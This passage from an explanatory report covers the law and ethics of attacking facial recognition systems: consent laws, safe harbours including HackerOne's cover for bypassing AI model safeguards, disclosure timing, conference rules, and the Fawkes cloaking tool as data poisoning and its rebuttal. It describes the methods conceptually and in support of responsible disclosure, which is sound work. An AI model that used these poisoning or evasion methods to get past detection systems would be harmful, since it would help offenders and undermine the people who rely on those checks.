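The vendor can't give permission on behalf of the people whose faces a tester uses. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a private company to get a written release before it collects a scan of somebody's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over a reckless or intentional one. Since 2024, each person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same method. A security company that negligently ran 100 people's faces through a matcher without releases could owe $100,000, even if the matcher's owner had approved the test.

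In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to biometric data that identifies a person. A tester generally needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground, such as scientific research with safeguards. Photographs from social media are a problem under both laws, because people who post a picture haven't agreed to let a stranger turn it into a biometric template. Using faces that belong to no real person, like those on Ibsen and colleagues' shirts, avoids most of the difficulty.

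#### Help from an AI model

Some researchers now use AI models to look for flaws, but the company behind the model may refuse to help. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examines ten bills in seven US states, including laws in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of them creates an offence for researchers or protects authorised security research that uses a leading AI model. Most require large AI developers to plan for cyberattacks. Disclose.io infers that this gives developers another reason to block requests that look like attacks, though AI companies were already refusing such requests before the bills existed. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, so a test that the system's owner has approved falls outside the definition.

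### A promise not to sue

A vendor can remove some of these risks with a safe harbour. In the Edinburgh survey, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had a safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of the others. This works out at roughly 54 of the 264 vendors having such a clause, or one in five. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that none of the companies that build the largest general-purpose models offered outside testers comprehensive protection.

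In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard text for AI research that its customers can adopt. Those that do agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action against it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party sues over authorised work. The exemptions are especially valuable for testing cloud services, given what the Copyright Office found.

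HackerOne has had a safe harbour for conventional security research since 2022, and new programmes adopt it by default. The AI version is optional and, according to HackerOne, covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and tests of robustness, which should include attacks with patterned glasses. The conventional version may be enough for an attack that replaces the camera's picture, since that exploits ordinary software. A company can adopt both, but once it turns on the AI version, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off. HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and not to withdraw the protection afterwards.

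Adopting the AI safe harbour text doesn't change a programme's scope. A bank could display the AI safe harbour badge on its HackerOne page without listing its face login as in scope, so researchers should check the scope before relying on the badge.

The promise also covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. If a bank adopts it but rents its face check from a vendor, the vendor can still sue a researcher who fools the check. The bank has agreed to support the researcher if that happens, which may help in court but can't prevent the case. The phone's maker, the state prosecutor and the person whose face the researcher borrowed aren't bound by the promise either. For the glasses that fool three matchers, the researcher would need a promise from each company. At the survey's rate of one in five, and again assuming independence, the chance that all three had made one would be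 less than 1%.

When they buy a face check, banks could improve these odds by requiring the vendor to extend the same safe harbour to anyone who tests the bank's app in good faith. Because a bank chooses its vendor and negotiates the contract, it has bargaining power that an individual researcher lacks.

### When the maker has to report

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected hardware and software to report vulnerabilities in their products when they learn that attackers are exploiting them. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

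The Act's notification deadline applies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's private report doesn't trigger it. If Hu and colleagues had disclosed their infrared screen under these rules, Microsoft would not have had to notify anyone unless it then learned that a thief was using such a screen, in which case it would have had 24 hours to do so.

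The duty therefore depends on what the maker knows, which seriously limits it for face checks. When a bank can see only that somebody passed, it can't tell the vendor that a particular fake worked, and the vendor has nothing to report. The Act covers phones, door terminals and the software kits inside banking apps, but not cars, which have their own safety rules. A face check that runs purely as an online service may also be outside the Act, unless it is part of a product the Act covers.

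From December 2027, manufacturers of covered products will also need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reporting flaws. The Act doesn't require manufacturers to pay researchers or to promise not to sue them.

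## When should an attack method be published?

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to tell the authorities when criminals exploit a flaw, but it doesn't settle what a researcher should tell the public. Someone who has found a way past a face login can publish the whole method, part of it or none of it.

Publishing an attack may be the only way to warn companies whose matchers the researcher never tested. A known publication date also gives vendors a stronger reason to finish a repair. Publication helps buyers compare products and helps users decide whether to leave a feature switched on. It also lets other people discover that an attack is weaker than it looked. When a team tried published road-sign attacks on four current cars, nearly all of the attempts failed.

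The main reason to hold back an attack method is that thieves can learn it from the paper, possibly months before the vendor has a fix. Some flaws in trained models may never be fixed. Researchers who wait can still publish later, which matters because publication can't be undone.

### Who gains from the knowledge

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that determine whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. It was written after OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a program that generates text, because people might use it to produce fake news. OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, an idea from software security, and its critics responded with other ideas from that field, such as the futility of secrecy. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers were borrowing these ideas too freely.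 Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because a patch may take only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and can reach users automatically. Other kinds of knowledge may have none of these advantages.

The decision to publish depends first on whether attackers would get the method anyway, by finding it themselves or hearing of it from one another. If so, publication does little extra harm. The same test applies to defenders, since a warning is useless to a company that already knows about the attack.

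It also matters who can use the method. The people who gain most from a paper are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply the method but not to discover it. What the researcher releases affects who is in that zone. A description of the idea helps experts who can write their own software, code helps people who couldn't have written it, and trained models help those who can't afford the training.

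Finally, a fix has to exist and reach the people who need it. Shevlane and Dafoe use door locks as an example of a fix that spreads badly. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and somebody would have had to change the locks in every building by hand. The researcher came from computer security, where publishing such methods was normal, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

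Researchers often also justify publishing an attack by saying that another team will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument and recommend asking which decision the whole field should adopt. That is the right question for a conference writing its rules, but a less convincing one for a single researcher, who achieves very little by withholding a paper if four other groups have already submitted theirs.

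Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can patch. This applies well to deepfakes of a relative asking for money, but less well to face matchers, which a vendor can usually change. They also leave out the wider benefits of open science, so their conclusion doesn't show that such papers should stay unpublished.

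### A camera flaw and a printed pattern

Publishing the USB camera flaw in Windows Hello was reasonable by most of these tests. Another researcher could have found it, since the USB standard was known to lack identity checks. An attacker needed special equipment and the victim's own computer, so few thieves could benefit from the paper. Microsoft could write a patch and send it to most customers through ordinary updates. It was sensible to report the flaw privately, wait for the patch and then publish in full, even though the patch was imperfect.

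Patterned glasses that fool a commercial matcher are harder to judge because a researcher could publish the general method, a finished pattern, or both. The method has been in print since 2016, so attackers would learn little from another paper explaining it. Publishing a finished pattern that works on a named bank's login would be riskier, because anyone with a printer could use it, provided that it works for wearers other than the one it was made for.

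The fix is uncertain too, since retraining may not stop the next pattern. If the matcher runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can at least raise the match threshold for everybody in an afternoon, but updating a door terminal may take almost as long as changing a lock. The bank can require a second login step without waiting for a better model, but it can't be expected to do so unless someone tells it about the glasses. It would be odd to treat the whole finding as too dangerous to publish because of one image file.

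### What an embargo costs

A simple model helps to show what an embargo depends on. Suppose that while an attack is secret, the few criminals who know it do 1 unit of damage a week. After publication the damage rises to 5 units a week, until a fix stops it. If the finder publishes after $t$ weeks and the fix arrives $d$ weeks later, the total damage is

$$C=1\cdot t+5\cdot d$$

The figures are invented, but they allow a comparison of three cases:

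- The finder stays silent and the vendor takes a year to fix the flaw. The damage is 52.
- The finder publishes at week 13, and the vendor hurries out a fix 4 weeks later. The damage is 13 + 20 = 33.
- The finder publishes at week 13, but the fix still takes until week 52. The damage is 13 + 195 = 208.

Publication is therefore the best or worst option, depending on whether it speeds up the repair. At these rates, it is better than a year of silence only if the fix follows within 7.8 weeks. A vendor that has to retrain a model, test it and update thousands of terminals could easily take longer.

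The other important assumption is that publication multiplies the damage by five. If publication raised the damage only to 1.5 units a week, the vendor would have 26 weeks instead of 7.8. For a phone that can be unlocked with a photograph of its owner, the multiplier is probably close to 1, because thieves could easily think of that without reading a paper. For a finished attack program that anyone can download, it could be far more than 5.

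The model also shows what the waiting is for. If the vendor can produce a fix within 4 weeks of publication, then publishing on the first day costs 20, which is less than the 33 for waiting 13 weeks. Waiting pays only if the vendor uses the time. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that it finishes the repair in secret by week 12, at a cost of 12, and that otherwise the cost is 33 as before. The embargo is then better than immediate publication if

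$$12q+33(1-q)<20\quad\Rightarrow\quad q>\frac{13}{21}\approx 62\%$$

A vendor that has repaired earlier flaws promptly has earned the wait, and one that ignored the last two reports probably hasn't.

Real fixes don't reach every device at once. If a tenth of devices never get the update, public misuse continues at 0.5 units a week, which adds 26 units over the next year. Keeping the flaw secret after the repair would reduce this misuse, but it would also discourage some people from installing the update.

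Some flaws will never be fixed. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) presents a hypothetical case in which researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business, and uses it to show that people may disagree about the right decision. In the model, publishing such a flaw reduces the damage only if more than 80% of those at risk protect themselves, which cuts the weekly damage after publication from 5 units to less than the 1 unit there would be without it. The case for telling bank customers is much stronger than the case for telling patients, because customers can go back to a password if the bank lets them, while patients can't easily do without an implant.

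Nobody has measured the weekly damage for any face check, so the model can't be used to choose between 45 days and 90. It is more useful for deciding what to ask the vendor, especially how long a repair would take and how many customers would receive it.

### What the conferences require

Many researchers have less freedom than this suggests, because they want to present their work at a conference that has its own rules. Security and computer vision conferences both publish attacks on facial recognition, but their requirements differ.

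The USENIX Security Symposium has the firmest rule on when to report a flaw. In its 2026 guidelines, it expects researchers to do so as soon as they discover the flaw, unless they have strong reasons to wait. Reviewers may reject a paper if its authors told nobody before submitting it and can't justify the delay. If many companies share a flaw, the guidelines suggest using a coordinating organisation. The call for the 2027 conference refers authors to the 2026 guidelines rather than repeating the rule.

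The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy allows a little longer. For 2027, it strongly recommends that researchers give notice before submitting a paper and requires them to do so by the deadline for answering reviewers. It grants extensions only in exceptional situations.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gives vendors more control over disclosure. Under the code of ethics in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. This works well if the owner has good procedures, but many AI vendors have no reporting channel, so the code, read literally, gives authors no guidance when they find flaws in those vendors' systems. Unico's bounty terms forbid publication without the company's consent, so the same reading would let Unico block a paper.

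The main computer vision conferences ask for defences instead. CVPR tells authors that if a new adversarial attack might give malicious people too much power, it expects defences and other mitigation, "as is standard in computer security". The ethics guidelines of ECCV, a European conference, use nearly the same words and have no rule about notifying vendors. The comparison with computer security is slightly inaccurate, because the two security conferences emphasise telling whoever can repair the system. A published defence is useful when a model has no vendor, but it does little for a bank's customers if the bank's supplier never reads the paper. The defence may also fail. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences that had passed peer review.

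#### Ethics statements and code

All five conferences ask authors to think about harm, though they differ in how much authors have to write. USENIX Security made an ethics appendix compulsory for 2026, and it had to cover everyone the research might affect. In its guidelines, USENIX warned that the right choice is sometimes not to publish, or not to do the research at all. It also said that approval from a university's ethics board isn't enough, because such boards may not know much about computer security. For 2027 USENIX has made the appendix optional, though it strongly encourages one and can still reject a paper on ethical grounds.

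IEEE S&P requires every author to fill in an ethics field and has a committee for papers that concern reviewers. A paper that presents a new kind of attack should discuss how people could use it for harm. NeurIPS requires a checklist but no separate section on social impact. Its main reviewers alone decide which papers to accept, and ethics review is mostly a second round for papers they have flagged (NeurIPS, 2026). CVPR and ECCV ask for a discussion when the possible harm is significant, and expect to reject papers over ethics only in exceptional cases.

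USENIX Security again has the strictest rule on code. Authors have to say where reviewers can find their code and data, or explain why they can't provide them. Acceptance depends on releasing whatever can safely be public, but "adversarial risk" is a valid reason to withhold something, and authors can still show it to the reviewers in confidence. This is a good arrangement for the glasses, since a reviewer could check the pattern without the conference making it public. IEEE S&P strongly encourages authors to share their materials if their paper is accepted. NeurIPS and CVPR encourage authors to submit code, and NeurIPS also asks for enough information for others to reproduce the results.

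The wait for conference proceedings can serve as an embargo. A paper submitted to USENIX Security on 26 January 2027 will appear in the proceedings on 11 August, 28 weeks later. Microsoft took the same amount of time to patch the infrared-screen attack. But both security conferences let authors post a preprint during review. If they post it on the day of submission, the vendor has only whatever notice it received beforehand.

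### Tools for hiding from facial recognition

These rules mostly assume that the vendor and the public are on the same side, but some researchers publish attacks because they think the system's operator is the threat. *Fawkes* (2020) describes a tool for people who don't want companies to build facial recognition models from their online photographs. Before posting a picture, the user runs it through the software, which makes small changes called a cloak. This is a form of data poisoning, because a model trained on cloaked pictures learns the wrong features for that person. The model should then fail to recognise an ordinary photograph of them taken later by a stalker or a security camera.

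The paper reported 100% success against face services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, and people had downloaded the tool 500,000 times by April 2021. Cherepanova and colleagues, who were promoting their own rival tool, LowKey, objected that these tests used a gallery of only 50 images. They also thought the cloaks were easier to see than the paper suggested. Their first objection is sound, because a gallery of 50 images is a poor substitute for a search engine that holds millions of faces.

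Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, made a more basic objection, which applies to LowKey as well. The user has to choose a cloak before posting the picture. The company that copies the picture can then choose its training method at leisure, and can try again with a better one next year. Cloaks therefore have to fool every future model, while the company needs only one model that resists them. If each new generation of models had a 20% chance of defeating a cloak, independently of the others, the chance that it survived five generations would be

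$$0.8^5\approx 33\%$$

The researchers tested this with more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 celebrities in turn, they cloaked all the pictures of that person that the model would learn from. The tools raised an ordinary model's error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%. The researchers then put other people's pictures through the same tools and trained the model to treat the cloaked and original versions alike. After that, it recognised people who used cloaks as accurately as it recognised everyone else.

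A company could defeat the tools without studying them, by using a different facial recognition model. The first version of Fawkes did substantial harm only to the model it was designed against. The second, from April 2021, failed against MagFace, a model published the month before. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, that the researchers had adapted for faces. Switching to a newer cloak didn't protect people who had already posted pictures with an older one. When half of a person's pictures had the old Fawkes cloak and half the new one, the model the new cloak was designed to defeat made errors only 6% of the time. Even one uncloaked picture online greatly weakened the protection, and most people have several.

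The experiments used tidy research pictures and only one cloaking user at a time, which may have made the company's task easier. But the argument about who moves second doesn't depend on either condition. An updated version of *Ulixes* (2020), a paper on another privacy tool, accepts that argument as a reason to look for methods that don't rely on poisoning.

#### Whose interests count?

Applying Shevlane and Dafoe's factors requires deciding who the attacker is, and people disagree about that. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues follow their field's custom of calling the user the attacker and the company the defender, but point out that the company is invading the user's privacy. From the user's side, privately reporting the "flaw" to a face search company and giving it three months to fix it would defeat the purpose of a tool meant to evade facial recognition.

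The operator's interests don't deserve much weight if it took the pictures without permission, but other people's interests may. A tool that hides a protester can also hide someone under a court order to stay away from a former partner. The USENIX guidelines make the same point about anonymity software, which protects people under repressive governments but also conceals criminals. This worry seems small for photo cloaks, since police can match a suspect against a booking photograph that the suspect couldn't alter. Face paint could do more harm because it works when the camera captures the face, although a guard is likely to notice it.

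The danger to the software's users is more serious. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that it may give them a false sense of security, leading them to post photographs they would otherwise have kept private. They could also detect cloaked pictures with 99.8% precision and recall, and they worry that police might single out people who use such tools. That precision would fall a long way in practice. If one online picture in 1,000 were cloaked and the detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of the rest, about two-thirds of the flagged pictures would be uncloaked. But a person whose whole album was flagged would still stand out.

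Publishing the rebuttal also had a downside, because the researchers released code that a face search company could use. It was still right to publish, because the company could have got the same result by waiting, and users needed to know about the weakness before they posted more pictures. The researchers concluded that people need laws against intrusive facial recognition, since no cloak can protect a picture indefinitely.

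Borsukiewicz and colleagues also offer their face paint as privacy protection, and it avoids part of this problem. Someone who paints their face chooses the pattern after the operator has chosen a model, and can change the design the following week. But anyone writing honest instructions for protesters would warn them that an operator who keeps the video can search it with a better model two years later.

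### NeuralHash

The weaknesses of Apple's NeuralHash, an image model, became public with no embargo. On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs being uploaded to its iCloud storage service against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. NeuralHash would convert each picture to a short code, called a hash, that was meant to stay the same if somebody resized the picture or changed its colours slightly. A match between hashes would count towards a report, so the system depended on different pictures having different hashes.

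On 18 August a Reddit user announced that iOS 14.3, released the previous December, already contained a version of NeuralHash, and published a way to extract it. Within hours another researcher, Cory Cornelius, posted a collision, two plainly different pictures with the same hash.

Apple told the news site Motherboard that this was a generic version and not the one it would use for iCloud. It also pointed to its other safeguards. An account would need about 30 matches before Apple could examine any of them, a second hash on Apple's servers would check the matches, and a person would then look at the pictures. Apple postponed the feature on 3 September, citing feedback from customers, advocacy groups and researchers, and abandoned it in December 2022. Privacy campaigners had objected from the day of the announcement, so the collisions were not the only pressure on Apple.

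Apple's reply dealt reasonably well with the fear that someone could frame an innocent person with harmless-looking pictures, but less well with the risk that offenders could evade detection. Someone with real abuse images could use an extracted model to alter them until their hashes no longer matched, and the later checks would miss them because those checks covered only matches. The children in such images therefore have an interest in that method not being published.

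The timing still favours publication. The iCloud check wasn't running, so a collision couldn't yet get anybody reported, and both weekly costs in the embargo model were close to zero. It was also the easiest time for Apple to change its design. If the same posts had appeared a year after launch, a private report would have been the better first step. But it would only have delayed attacks, since anyone willing to take the software apart could extract a model that runs on millions of phones.

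### Between silence and full publication

Most researchers have options between saying nothing and releasing everything, and each option obstructs different people. They can delay the paper, withhold the code, leave out the vendors' names or give some of the material only to people who ask for it.

Delaying publication keeps the method from attackers, but also from defenders who don't get a private report. Delay makes the most sense when a repair is on its way. There may never be a complete repair for the glasses that fool three companies' matchers, so the researcher and the vendors would do better to agree on a publication date and on what the vendors can finish by then.

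Withholding code mainly stops people who couldn't write it themselves. While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding it back was futile. They showed that determined people could copy it, but not that every fraudster could. The criminals in the court records mostly relied on ready-made apps, so keeping a finished tool off the internet may be more useful than the students' experiment suggests. Withholding code also makes work harder for other researchers, who have to rebuild the attack before they can check it. Publishing the success rate and the number of attempts, which Adversa left out of its PimEyes demonstration, would partly make up for this.

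Leaving out vendors' names, as the LiveBugger study did, protects the companies more than their customers. Researchers could state in the paper when they will release the names, so that vendors can't stay anonymous indefinitely while doing nothing.

Giving access on request can keep a tool available for checking without making it public. The largest version of Grover, a program that generates fake news so that others can learn to detect it, was at first available only to researchers who emailed, and became public several months later. CVPR likewise suggests "gated release" for risky models. However, somebody has to read the requests, and a busy academic is poorly placed to tell a bank's security engineer from a fraudster who has set up a plausible company. A coordinator such as CERT/CC might do this better if it had the staff.

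Publishing a defence can need the same care as publishing an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend putting extra work into defensive tools and releasing them first, but they warn that an attacker can practise against a public detector. When the Grover team removed the articles its detector caught, the remaining fakes were harder to detect. A researcher who has built a good deepfake detector could therefore share it privately with banks and face-check vendors and publish only its error rates.
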